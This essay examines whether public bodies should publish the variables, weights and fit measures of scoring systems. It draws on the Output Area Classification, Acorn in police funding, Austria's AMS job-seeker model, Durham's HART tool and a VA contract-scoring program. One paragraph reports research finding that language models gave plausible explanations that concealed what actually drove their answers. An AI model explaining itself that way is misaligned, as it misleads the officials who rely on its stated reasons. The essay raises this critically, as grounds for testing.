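# Should public bodies have to publish the variables, weights and within-class variation of the AI scores they use?

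## How did official crime statistics move from Acorn to an open classification?

Public bodies use scoring systems to share out money, choose whom to inspect and judge how risky a person is. A scoring system is any procedure that turns data about a person or place into a number or class for use in a decision. These systems range from points tables that a clerk could work through by hand to large AI models. The variables are the items of data that go in, such as age or housing tenure. A weight is how much a variable counts towards the result. A class is the band in which a case ends up, such as "high risk". Public bodies often buy a system, or the data for it, from a company (the vendor), which may treat the workings as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

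Public bodies could be required to publish the variables, weights and within-class variation of the scores they use. Within-class variation, which is how much the cases in one class differ from each other, gets the least attention. A label describes a typical member of the class, but a person in that class may be nothing like that member.

People call a scoring system a "black box" either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because the workings are too complex to follow. Publication helps only with the first problem. A ten-line points table is a black box to people outside the company only until the vendor publishes it. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, can contain billions of numbers set by training. Engineers call these numbers weights too, but no single one has a plain meaning, as a weight in a points table does. A vendor's unpublished AI model is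 therefore both secret and hard to follow. Publishing all its weights would let others run and test it, which is useful, but they may still be unable to explain a particular result.

Statisticians producing the official crime statistics for England and Wales have used both a commercial classification of neighbourhoods and an open one. The methods involved are old and fairly simple, so secrecy is the only difficulty in this small case.

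### Acorn and its public users

A geodemographic classification sorts small areas into types by the characteristics of their residents. Gale, Singleton and colleagues argue in *Creating the 2011 Area Classification for Output Areas (2011 OAC)* that the method for building one has not changed fundamentally since the 1970s. The builder collects data on every small area, puts the variables on a common scale and runs a clustering program to group similar areas. Someone then names each group and writes a short description of it, called a "pen portrait". The builder has to make judgements at every step, from which data to use to how many groups to create.

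The technique began in the public sector. Richard Webber, who designed Acorn, first worked on neighbourhood types for Liverpool's council in the 1970s, as Mathieson (2005) recounted in the *Health Service Journal*. Webber divided the city's poor districts into four kinds because their needs differed. People in the older terraces, for instance, had bad housing and strong social networks, while new council estates had a particular problem with young offenders. Public money for this work ran out after the Conservatives won the 1979 election, and Webber moved to commercial classifications. He designed the two main British ones: Acorn (A Classification of Residential Neighbourhoods), owned by CACI, and Mosaic, owned by the credit-data firm Experian. Companies used them to decide where to open shops and who to send advertising to.

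Government then began to use Acorn. By 2005, according to Mathieson, the education department and the annual British Crime Survey were using it, and it was part of the calculation of local government funding. Health bodies were trying it too, at lower prices than CACI charged private firms. David Newsom, a doctor who had used Mosaic to study vaccine take-up in the London borough of Brent, found it useful but was unsure how well anyone had validated it for medical data. He said that its owner had an interest in not divulging the fine details, and that its private status had made the research hard to publish. Jammi Rao, a director of public health in Birmingham, turned Acorn down for a stop-smoking campaign because family doctors' records already named the smokers, and because some individuals have needs that their area's type does not show. Publication would have addressed Newsom's concerns,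 but not Rao's objection to judging people by their neighbours.

CACI has disclosed some of how Acorn works. When the company stopped relying on the census, it issued a technical document on the new method, and its partner John Rae gave Miller an interview about it in *Taking leave of the census*. Rae described the new inputs as a mixture of open data, other administrative data and private datasets. Many vendors of scores disclose less, but an outsider still cannot rebuild the classification without the private datasets.

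### The change in the tables

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of people whether they have been victims of crime in the past twelve months. The Home Office ran it as the British Crime Survey until the Office for National Statistics (ONS) took it over in 2012. One way statisticians break down the results is by type of neighbourhood, which requires a classification.

The Home Office's user guide of July 2011 described Acorn as having 56 types in five broad groups, from "Wealthy Achievers" to "Hard Pressed" (Home Office, 2011). Acorn was still available on the survey dataset, but the demographic tables in the annual bulletin now used the Output Area Classification (OAC), a free official classification that researchers build from census data. ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) describes the same arrangement in nearly the same words, though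 Acorn now has 62 types in seven groups. The OAC therefore replaced Acorn in the published tables some time before July 2011, but researchers with the survey data can still use Acorn.

Neither body gives a reason for the change. Both describe the OAC as freely available and as a complement to the commercial products, which suggests they did not reject Acorn for its secrecy. The OAC's builders do explain why they made it, and their reasons are mostly about money and licences. Gale and colleagues point out that the 2001 census was the first released with open access instead of under licence, so anyone could build products on it without complex or costly permissions. They wanted an alternative for users who could not afford the commercial classifications, and some of the users they surveyed said that cost put them off. They also wanted a fully transparent method that others could reproduce.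 Users were less emphatic about this, seeing the open-source approach as an advantage in certain fields of work. These are reasons for building a free classification, and the crime statisticians may have adopted it for any of them or simply because it was the official one.

### What the OAC's builders publish

Researchers have classified neighbourhoods across the whole United Kingdom after every census since 1971, according to *A neighbourhood Output Area Classification from the 2021 and 2022 UK censuses*. Since 2001 they have classified output areas, the smallest units for which the census offices release results. In 2001 an output area had at least 40 households and 100 people, and England and Wales had 175,434 of them.

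ONS made the first OAC with the University of Leeds. In *Creating the UK National Statistics 2001 output area classification*, Vickers and Rees (2007) explain how they used 41 census variables to place every output area in one of seven clusters. ONS released the result as a National Statistic, with a good deal of supporting and descriptive material. Gale and colleagues later praised the method's openness but noted a practical problem with its use of SPSS, a statistics package that requires a licence.

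The 2011 edition, which University College London produced with ONS as co-sponsor, was the most open. Its builders worked in R, a free programming language, and put all their code on the public site GitHub so that others could reproduce, adapt and criticise the classification. Others soon adapted it to classify London and, separately, workplaces. The paper also sets out the team's judgements, which readers could not otherwise dispute. The team began with 167 candidate variables, dropped 86, kept 41 as they stood and merged the other 40 into 19 composites, which left 60. They then tested 27 ways of preparing the data. They concede that the combination they chose, with eight main clusters, could be called arbitrary, but defend it by how well the clusters held together and by what users had asked for.

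Two of the team's other choices are relevant to scores in general. Users had asked how uncertain each assignment was, so the team calculated each output area's distance from the average of its class, which measures how well the class fits that area. The team also expected public bodies to be the main users, so they avoided class names that might sound insulting (Mosaic had a type called "white van culture" in 2005), and ONS reviewed the names before approving them.

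The newest edition covers the censuses of March 2021 and March 2022. The Geographic Data Service, a research service, developed it with ONS. *Output Area Classification (2021/2)* (2025), the edition's entry in the service's data catalogue, offers a methodological paper, pen portraits, atlases for local authorities and a numbered version history. The history shows, for example, that the class "Generational Migrants" became "Migrant Families" in the version of January 2025. The service made this version an open dataset only in December 2025, and it supplies an earlier, modelled version only on request, to researchers who want to reproduce results.

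The catalogue entry lists neither the code nor the distance of each area from its class average, the two disclosures that set the 2011 edition apart. This omission is only weak evidence that the builders dropped them, but it does mean that users cannot count on finding them and that no rule requires each new edition to match the last.

| | 2001 edition | 2011 edition | 2021/2 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
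| Variables | 41, from the census | 60, from the census; ONS publishes the list | From the census; pen portraits explain the variables and terms |
| Classes (supergroups, groups, subgroups) | 7, 21, 52 | 8, 26, 76 | 8, 21, 52 |
| Method | Journal paper | Journal paper and doctoral thesis | Methodological paper; journal article on an earlier version |
| Code | Work done in SPSS, under licence | R code on GitHub | No mention in the catalogue entry |
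| Class descriptions | Supporting and descriptive material | Names and pen portraits | Pen portraits and local atlases |
| Measure of fit | Averages for each level, which the 2011 team reported | Distance for every area, and averages for each level | No mention in the catalogue entry |

### Where Acorn still moves money

Acorn still plays a more consequential role in police funding. The Home Office's *Police grant report (England and Wales) 2026 to 2027* (2026) distributes about £10.8 billion among 43 local policing bodies, including a main grant of £5.95 billion. The shares of the main grant are based on a formula the Home Office applied in 2013–14. Each year since, every force's grant has changed by the same percentage, apart from a few special adjustments.

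The formula is a scoring system, a weighted sum whose weights are all published. Two of its variables are Acorn classes. The Home Office multiplies the share of an area's residents who live in "Hard Pressed" neighbourhoods by 0.8907 in one part of the sum and by 2.9150 in another, and it subtracts 2.6187 times the share who live among "Wealthy Achievers". An area where 30% of residents live in Hard Pressed neighbourhoods therefore scores about 1.14 more per resident than an otherwise identical area with none, on top of a basic amount of 14.14. However, the variables that make a neighbourhood Hard Pressed are not public. The reader gets only a reference to data that CACI released in 2012 and built from the 2001 census and "updated lifestyle data". Neither class appears among the seven main groups that ONS lists for Acorn in 2026, so the grant now uses categories that CACI has retired.

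In July 2015 the Home Office proposed replacing the formula with a simpler one, under which about a third of the money would depend on an Acorn indicator. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee the forces, could not reproduce the department's figures. They needed a licence for the Acorn data to check them, and the Devon and Cornwall commissioner's office paid around £2,000 for one, as The Independent reported. In November the Home Office admitted in a letter to that office that it had used an older classification. It had meant to use CACI's newer "urban adversity" group, which had replaced "Hard Pressed", according to the ministerial statement under *Police* in Hansard.

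The Independent's *Police cuts* reports that, on the correct data, the Metropolitan Police's expected loss shrinks from £184 million to about £3 million and the West Midlands' gain falls from £37 million to £9 million. Commissioners complained that the Home Office would not supply revised figures for each force and left them to work these out themselves. The Labour peer Lord Rosser told the House of Lords that the mistake had come to light only through work by forces that had to pay for the data (Hansard, 2015). The policing minister, Mike Penning, postponed the reform and kept the existing formula for the following year, according to BBC News' *Error forces delay to police funding changes, minister says*. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee thought the department should consider compensating commissioners for what they had spent on commercial data, which the West Midlands Police and Crime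 Commissioner welcomed. The old formula is still in force, and the Home Office now promises a review in its *Guide to the police allocation formula*.

The error was the Home Office's own rather than a flaw in Acorn, and the commissioners found it without seeing how CACI builds its classes. They needed the class for each area and a clear label for the edition. With a free classification and a public version history, they could have had both on the first day of the consultation. This is a good argument for free access to the inputs of a public formula, but a weak one for publishing a vendor's internal weights.

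### How far the comparison reaches

The OAC shows that an official body can publish a classification's variables, method and fit, and that people will keep using it. For several reasons, this was easier for the OAC than it would be for most AI scores.

The crime tables use the OAC to describe places for statistical purposes. If an output area fits its class poorly, a table becomes slightly less precise and nobody loses anything. The police formula is closer to the cases that worry people because the class affects funding, though the money goes to a whole force area with hundreds of thousands of residents. Many AI scores attach to a named person, who may be investigated or lose a benefit as a result. The case for disclosure is stronger there, but so are some of the objections. For example, a person given a fraud score might well try to game it, which nobody has reason to do with a crime table.

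The OAC also does not predict an outcome. Its builders wanted a general summary of the population, and they judged it by how tightly the areas in each class cluster and whether users found it helpful. Unlike a neighbourhood type, a score meant to forecast reoffending or fraud can make wrong predictions, so its users need to know how often it does, and distance from a class average does not measure that.

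ONS also had no vendor to compensate and needed no private supplier's permission, because the census belongs to the state. The census offices had already altered any figures that might identify a person or household before the OAC's builders received them. Acorn's makers, who use a mixture of open, administrative and private sources, are in a different position, as is any public body that has bought a score trained on data it has never seen. Such a body may be willing to publish everything it holds but have very little to publish.

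## What would publishing the variables and weights reveal?

A list of variables shows what a scoring system takes into account and what it leaves out. The weights should show how much each variable counts, and in some kinds of model they do. In other kinds, the weights do not exist as separate numbers, or there are too many for anyone to read. If a law required public bodies to publish "the weights", one body might release a single page that anyone could check, and another a file of several hundred gigabytes that nobody could interpret.

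### Clustering

The OAC has no weights to publish because its builders treated all 60 variables alike. Some characteristics of a neighbourhood still count for much more than others because of the way the method adds them up.

Gale and colleagues prepared the census counts for the 2011 edition in three steps. First, they turned each count into a percentage, such as the percentage of households living in flats. Most variables were skewed, with a few areas far above the rest, so they then applied the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(x + √(x² + 1)), which squeezes high values together. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is 0.56 and the step from 50% to 100% is 0.69, although the second covers fifty times as many percentage points. Finally, they range-standardised each variable by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by the gap between its lowest and highest, so that every variable ran from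 0 to 1.

The clustering program, k-means, begins by placing a chosen number of points (k of them) at random among the data. It assigns every area to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its areas, and repeats both steps until no area changes class. The points are then the centres of the classes. "Nearest" means the smallest squared Euclidean distance:

d² = (x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (x₆₀ − c₆₀)²

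Here x₁ is the area's value on the first variable and c₁ is the class average on that variable. The random start can affect the final classes, so the builders ran the program 10,000 times and kept the result with the smallest total distance between areas and their centres.

The formula contains no weights, so every variable has a weight of 1, but a characteristic counts more when several variables measure it. Suppose a classification uses only two variables, marriage and flats. One area lies 0.4 from the centre of class P on marriage and 0.1 on flats, and 0.1 from the centre of class Q on marriage and 0.5 on flats. Its squared distance is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 from P and 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 from Q, so it goes into P. If the classification adds two variables that measure almost the same thing as marriage, such as the share of single people and the share of married-couple households, the marriage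 gap is counted three times. The squared distances become about 0.49 and 0.28, and the area moves to Q.

Census variables often overlap like this. In the version of the data for which the paper gives results, 104 of the 167 candidate variables had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, with at least one other. (At a correlation of 1, two variables rise and fall exactly together.) The share of households made up of a married couple was correlated this strongly with 17 other variables. Gale and colleagues say that correlated variables act like a weight, which was one reason they dropped or merged so many to get down to 60.

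They also reran the clustering, leaving out one variable at a time, and found that housing variables, such as the share of flats or terraced houses, made the classes looser. They kept some of these anyway, because a classification without them would not have reflected what neighbourhoods are physically like.

The builders of both the 2001 and 2011 editions rejected explicit weights, which some commercial systems use to deal with skewed variables, because they thought weighting too subjective. Choosing variables is subjective too. The 2011 team split the over-65s into two age variables because the population was ageing, and it added variables on ethnic background, country of birth and spoken English. These choices are reasonable for a general-purpose classification, but each added variable puts another term into the distance, which changes how much age and ethnicity count, much as an explicit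 weight would.

Spread has a similar effect. Range standardisation gives every variable the same minimum and maximum, but areas can still be more spread out on one variable than on another. If areas typically lie 0.25 from the average on one variable and 0.05 on another, the first contributes 25 times as much to the squared distance.

A reader who has only the list of variables can spot the ones that overlap and guess at their combined influence. With the data and code, which the 2011 team also released, the reader can delete a variable, run the program again and count how many areas change class. That count measures the variable's influence better than any published weight. If a commercial firm announced that it gave home ownership a weight of 2, nobody could tell whether home ownership had a large or small influence without knowing the other variables and their correlations.

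### Regression and the Austrian employment service

Publishing weights makes most sense for a regression, which adds up a fixed number for each characteristic. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), published part of a regression model built by the research firm Synthesis Forschung. The AMS wanted to use the model to estimate each unemployed person's chance of finding work and to sort people into three groups that would get different support. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method and includes one of the equations with all its coefficients, which are the weights in a regression.

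The model defines short-term success as working at least 90 unsubsidised days within seven months, and long-term success as working at least 180 days within two years. People with a chance of short-term success above 66% go into the high group, those with a chance of long-term success below 25% go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

The printed equation estimates the short-term chance at the start of a spell of unemployment. It begins with 0.10 and adds a number for each characteristic that applies:

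| Characteristic | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30–49; 50 or over | −0.13; −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country; of a non-EU country | +0.16; −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school; higher school or university | +0.28; +0.01 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Occupation in production | +0.17 |
| Lives in a district of labour-market type 2; 3; 4; 5 | −0.34; −0.18; −0.83; −0.82 |
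| Employed for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Registered with the AMS in one; two; three or four of those years | +0.65; +1.19; +1.98 |
| An earlier spell with the AMS of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Took part in a support measure; training; subsidised work | −0.57; −0.21; −0.43 |

The logistic formula then turns the total, z, into a chance between 0 and 1:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

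None of the characteristics in the table applies to a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, a service occupation, steady past employment and a home in a type 1 district. His total is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. An apprenticeship would raise the total to 0.38 and the chance to 59%.

Anyone can work out other cases. One example is an Austrian man of 35 who has completed an apprenticeship, works in services and lives in a type 1 district. He has had steady work apart from one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. His total is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives him a chance of 71% and puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record who also has care duties loses 0.14 for being a woman and 0.15 for the care duties. Her total of 0.61 gives her a chance of 65% and puts her in the middle group.

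A father with care duties would not lose the 0.15, because care duties count for women only. This rule appears in a note elsewhere in the document, not in the equation. The document's count of possible combinations of characteristics confirms it. Holl and colleagues give the total as 81,000, but the factors they print beside it multiply to 108,000. The lower figure is correct only if care duties divide women into two groups and leave men in one.

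The coefficients come from cases in 2015 and 2016. They show that women in those years found work less often than men with the same values on the other variables, but they do not show why. If employers discriminated against women, the coefficient for women reflects that, and the AMS would have applied it to women who registered later.

Other entries in the table are less expected. People who had registered with the AMS in three or four of the past four years score much better than people who had never registered. A likely explanation is seasonal work, since hotels and building firms often lay people off and then rehire them. A university degree adds almost nothing, perhaps because the model groups graduates with everyone who finished a higher school. Readers can see these rules and argue about whether they are fair or sensible. They can also see which factors are missing. According to the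 Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the system took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

The coefficients need careful reading because their effect in percentage points depends on a person's starting chance. A coefficient of −0.14 lowers an even chance by about 3.5 percentage points, but a 92% chance by only about one.

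A lower score is not always bad for the person, either. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains that the AMS meant to give the most support to the middle group. The woman in the example might therefore have received more help than the man. People in the low group would have had access to 90–95% of the support measures but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. To judge whether the minus signs harm women, a reader therefore also needs to know the thresholds and what support each class receives. *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), written for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, examines the separate question of whether sorting people in this way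 makes support more effective.

The bigger problem is that the document prints only one equation. Placement in the low group depends on the long-term chance, but the document omits the equation for it, so a reader could not work out whether a given person would fall into that group. The firm also made new estimates every three months up to the end of the second year of a spell, and then at 30, 36 and 48 months. It used separate models for young people, migrants and people with interrupted careers, so the whole system could have contained dozens of equations.

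A more detailed version of the short-term equation has also become public. It has 371 terms, most of which apply only to combinations of characteristics, such as being a woman *and* aged 50 or over. In this version the coefficient for being a woman is +0.15, but many of the subtractions have moved into the combinations, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model now favours women. The man from the example gets 68% and the woman 63%, which still puts them in different groups. The meaning of a coefficient depends on what else is in the equation, so publishing only a few coefficients could mislead people even if every number were correct.

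### The dispute over the Austrian model

Publishing the equation gave critics something exact to criticise, but Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, calls the Austrian discussion a big "Pallawatsch", or muddle. She traces the idea for the model to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping the unemployed.

Some critics wanted more than the equation. In June 2019 a campaigner from the digital-rights group epicenter.works asked for a copy of the source code. The AMS (2019) began its reply by naming the open-source programs that Synthesis had used, such as the database PostgreSQL. These programs are separate from the model's own code. Anyone can download PostgreSQL, and it contains nothing about job seekers.

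The data protection authority then opened a case on its own initiative. On 16 August 2020 it banned the system with effect from 1 January 2021, when AMS advisers were due to start using it routinely, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the authority reasoned that a public body needs a sufficiently specific law before it can process personal data, and that the law on the AMS described only its general tasks. The authority also thought that profiling created new information about people, and that the law would have to mention this expressly. Finally, it feared that some advisers would simply adopt the score. That would break Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

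The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. The court found that the score contained no new information, because a human adviser who assesses the same facts also has to weigh them. It also accepted that the advisers made the final decision. The data protection authority challenged this judgment before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which annulled it on 21 December 2023.

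By then the EU's Court of Justice had held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what someone else does next. The Federal Administrative Court therefore had to look more closely at how AMS advisers used the result. On 1 September 2025 it again decided for the AMS. As PPC Land reports, the court found that advisers were trained to make their own assessment, always interviewed the person beforehand and sometimes had to depart from the score. The program could not overwrite their corrections, and the AMS monitored how often they made them.

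Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal, and that the ruling supports continued use of the tool. However, the AMS had to delete all its work on the system in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that almost all of the investment of about €2.5 million was lost and that the AMS would not revive the project.

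The case depended on whether a law permitted the processing and on how much the advisers would rely on the score. The coefficients could not have settled either question, and secrecy was not among the authority's reasons for the ban. This limits what publication can do, but it is hardly a reason not to publish. Outsiders needed the equation to calculate how much the model lowered a person's score for being a woman.

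Kopf also said that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of regression. There would then be no table of 22 coefficients to publish.

### Tree ensembles and the score inside the score

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions. The first might be whether a suspect is under 25, the next whether the police have arrested them in the past year, and so on until the tree reaches a forecast. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so age may matter a great deal for one suspect and hardly at all for another. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of past cases, and combines their forecasts by vote. It has no coefficients, but a public body could publish each tree's questions, their cut-off points and their order.

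Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), two of whom had helped develop the tool, described it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. It forecast whether, within two years, a person in custody would commit a serious offence (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Officers could use the forecast when deciding whom to offer Checkpoint, a programme that let people at moderate risk avoid prosecution if they kept to certain conditions.

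HART used 34 variables, most of them about the person's past contact with the police. Its 509 trees contained about 4.2 million decision points, too many to make sense of by reading the trees one by one. But a researcher with a copy of the model could enter an imaginary suspect, change the age from 20 to 40 and see how many of the trees gave a different prediction.

Statisticians often summarise a forest by "variable importance". They shuffle the values of one variable among the cases and measure how much less accurate the forecasts become. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the forest relied heavily on that variable. Variable importance is useful to publish, but overlapping variables distort it in the opposite direction from k-means. If three variables carry nearly the same information, shuffling one does little harm because the forest can still use the other two. Each then looks unimportant,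 even if the forest depends heavily on what they have in common. Variable importance also doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the forecast risk.

One of HART's 34 variables was the suspect's class in Mosaic, Experian's commercial classification. The developers included it in their published list of variables, but readers still could not see which data Experian's private scoring system had used or how it had combined them. The police funding formula has the same gap where it uses Acorn classes.

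In April 2018 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch publicised HART's use of Mosaic. It objected to the police using a marketing product to help decide how to treat suspects, and to crude class names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Durham later removed Mosaic from the model and has since stopped using HART.

This is an argument for publishing the list of variables even when nobody can understand the rest of the model. Campaigners were able to object to one variable without understanding the model's 4.2 million decision points. It also suggests that when a variable is itself a bought-in score, the public body should have to publish that score's variables too, or at least state that it does not know them. Otherwise a vendor could combine any awkward set of variables into one harmless-looking number.

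### Neural networks and large language models

A neural network has many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Training adjusts all the weights together until the outputs fit the examples. After the first layer, each weight applies to a mixture of the original inputs, so it doesn't belong to age or income alone.

Some developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish the weights. In 2024, Meta released a version of its Llama model with 405 billion weights. But someone who downloads them cannot look up how much two job changes would count against an applicant. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside such models, but not yet well enough to work out how much each fact in a case file contributed to the result.

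The weights also explain little because they belong to a general-purpose model, which one public body may use to summarise letters and another to rank applications. A body turns the model into a scoring system by deciding which text to feed in, what to ask for and what staff do with the answer. These decisions are not in the weights, but the body can publish them even if it rents the model from a company that publishes nothing.

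In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had a program that used a language model to decide which of its contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. A software engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote the program. It scored contracts instead of people, but it put cases into classes as other such systems do. ProPublica obtained the code and published the prompts, the written instructions to the model, in June of that year.

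ProPublica's reporters could explain much of what had gone wrong without looking at any weights. The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The prompts asked whether the department's own staff could do the work, but gave no information about what the staff did or how much it cost. The model was also old and cheap, and it put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The program marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Its author admitted that it made mistakes and said that people were supposed to check the contracts it flagged.

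The most useful disclosures for a language model follow from cases like this:

- The exact **model version**. Vendors update and replace their models, and the same prompt can put a case in a different class afterwards. "We use ChatGPT" is not enough.
- The full **prompt**, including definitions and examples. If it tells the model to look for "signs of an unstable household", readers can ask what those signs are and who chose them.
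- The **inputs**, meaning the kinds of documents and data that reach the model and anything the program cuts off. These are the closest thing to a list of variables. They are a less exact one, because a model that reads a whole letter may react to spelling, a foreign name or a remark about illness that nobody thought of as a variable.
- The **thresholds and settings**. If the model returns a number from 0 to 100, readers need the score at which something happens. If it answers only yes or no, as in the veterans' case, the wording of the prompt does the work of a threshold. Some settings add randomness, so the body should also publish how often the same case gets a different answer when it runs the model twice.
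- The **test results**. These should include how often the model was wrong on cases where the right answer is known, and for which groups.

Tests can also provide some of the information a coefficient would have given. A public body could take a thousand old case files, change only the sex of the applicant and run each file both ways. If women's scores came out three points lower on average, readers would learn roughly what readers of the Austrian equation learned from the −0.14. The public body could repeat the test for age, nationality or district. However, each result holds only for that model version, that prompt and that kind of case, and an average may hide large effects in opposite directions. The AMS equation covered all its characteristics at once, but there is no complete list of what to test in a language model, so tests cover only the characteristics somebody thought to try.

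Publishing a model's own explanations of its scores might not reveal how it reached them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but a newer model's explanation still needs checking against what happens to the score when the facts change. An official might well trust a score more when it comes with fluent reasons, without having any better grounds to do so.

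Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests, and renting a model causes the most trouble here. A university could check a public body's figures using a published prompt and a set of invented cases, but only while the vendor offers the same version of the model. Once the vendor withdraws it, nobody outside the company can run it, and people who want to challenge a decision made the year before have only the records the public body kept.

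## How alike are the people who get the same score?

Variables and weights show how a scoring system sorts cases into classes, but not how much anyone can infer about a case from its class. People with the same score can differ in their characteristics. For example, one "high-risk" suspect may have three past arrests and another twenty. They can also differ in their outcomes, since some of these suspects will reoffend and others will not. The OAC doesn't forecast outcomes, so its builders measured only differences in characteristics.

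### Distance from the class average

The usual measure of variation in characteristics is the within-cluster sum of squares, which the k-means program behind the OAC makes as small as it can. For one class, the formula that Vickers, Rees and Birkin, in *Creating the National Classification of Census Output Areas*, give for the 2001 edition is:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of area i on variable j, and z̄ⱼ is the class average on that variable. E is the sum of the squared distances between each area and its class average.

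Suppose two classes contain three areas each, and there are only two variables, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Flats | Over-65s | Squared distance from class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, area 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| Class A, area 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.0004 |
| Class A, area 3 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.0008 |
| Class B, area 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0625 |
| Class B, area 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0625 |
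| Class B, area 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.2250 |

Both classes average 0.30 on flats and 0.20 on over-65s, so they would get the same pen portrait. That portrait would fit every area in class A and none in class B, where the average falls between two areas with few flats and one with a great many. The sum of squares is 0.0016 for A and 0.35 for B, more than 200 times as large.

The sum grows with the number of areas, so builders usually report an average distance instead. They can shrink either figure by adding classes, until every area has its own class and the figure is zero, so a measure of fit means little unless readers also know how many classes there are. Vickers and colleagues compared different numbers of classes for the top level of the 2001 edition. Average distance was almost the same for six, seven and eight classes, and they chose seven because it gave the most even class sizes of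 the three.

Percentiles are easier to read than distances. Vickers and colleagues drew a bar for each class showing the share of flats from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with the average marked. Two of the smallest classes are both called "Public Housing", but the bars show that the share of flats varies much less in one than in the other.

### What the published distances revealed

Distances for individual areas were public for the 2001 edition, as they were for the 2011 one. Each of the 223,060 output areas in the 2001 edition had seven distances, one to the average of each main class. The Office for National Statistics' *National Statistics 2001 area classification of Super Output Areas and Data Zones* provides the same kind of data for larger areas, under an open licence.

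All seven distances are much more useful than the distance to the assigned class alone, because readers can see which class came second. Slingsby, Dykes and Wood (2011), in *Exploring Uncertainty in Geodemographics with Interactive Graphics*, built software that maps the distances and shows the census variables behind them. One output area in north London was almost equally close to "City Living" and "Multicultural", and they found this was common across large parts of London. Areas in Scotland tended to be less typical of their classes than areas elsewhere. Nearly every area in the country was fairly close to "Typical Traits".

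Near-ties like these can change the totals. *Visualisation of Uncertainty in a Geodemographic Classifier* (Slingsby, Tate and Fisher, 2014) uses Leicester as its test area, where "Prospering Suburbs" has the largest population if every area goes to its nearest class. The researchers instead gave each area a class at random, with closer classes more likely, and repeated this 1,000 times. "Typical Traits" then had the largest population, because it is close to most areas but rarely the closest. The experiment is simple, and closeness is not really a probability, since an area has no "true" class. But it shows that a count of residents by class depends partly on the rule that each area belongs wholly to one class. A funding formula that uses such counts, as the police grant does with Acorn, depends on that rule too.

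An alternative is to give each area a degree of membership in every class. Fisher and Tate (2015), in *Modelling Class Uncertainty in the Geodemographic Output Area Classification*, used the published distances to compare two ways of doing this. In the fuzzy method, an area's memberships must add up to 1. In the possibilistic method, each membership depends only on the distance to that class. With the usual settings, the possibilistic formula is:

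membership = 1 / (1 + d²/η)

Here d is the distance, and η is the squared distance at which membership falls to one half. In an example with two classes, both with η = 1, an area with a squared distance of 0.5 from each has a fuzzy membership of 0.5 in both. So does an area with a squared distance of 9 from each, although it resembles neither. The possibilistic memberships are 0.67 in both classes for the nearer area and 0.1 for the farther one. Fisher and Tate preferred the possibilistic method because the fuzzy one can place an area in classes it hardly resembles.

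The possibilistic method also needs a setting for how quickly membership falls with distance. Fisher, Tate and Slingsby (2014), in *Type-2 Fuzzy Sets Applied to Geodemographic Classification*, varied this setting and found that some areas' memberships changed far more than others'. A public body that publishes a measure of fit should therefore say how it calculated the measure.

### What expert users made of them

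Slingsby, Dykes and Wood showed their software to six experienced users of the OAC. Four were analysts at Leicestershire County Council, one worked for the Greater London Authority and one was an academic. The researchers demonstrated the graphics, operated the software while each person explored areas they knew, and then asked the users what they had learned.

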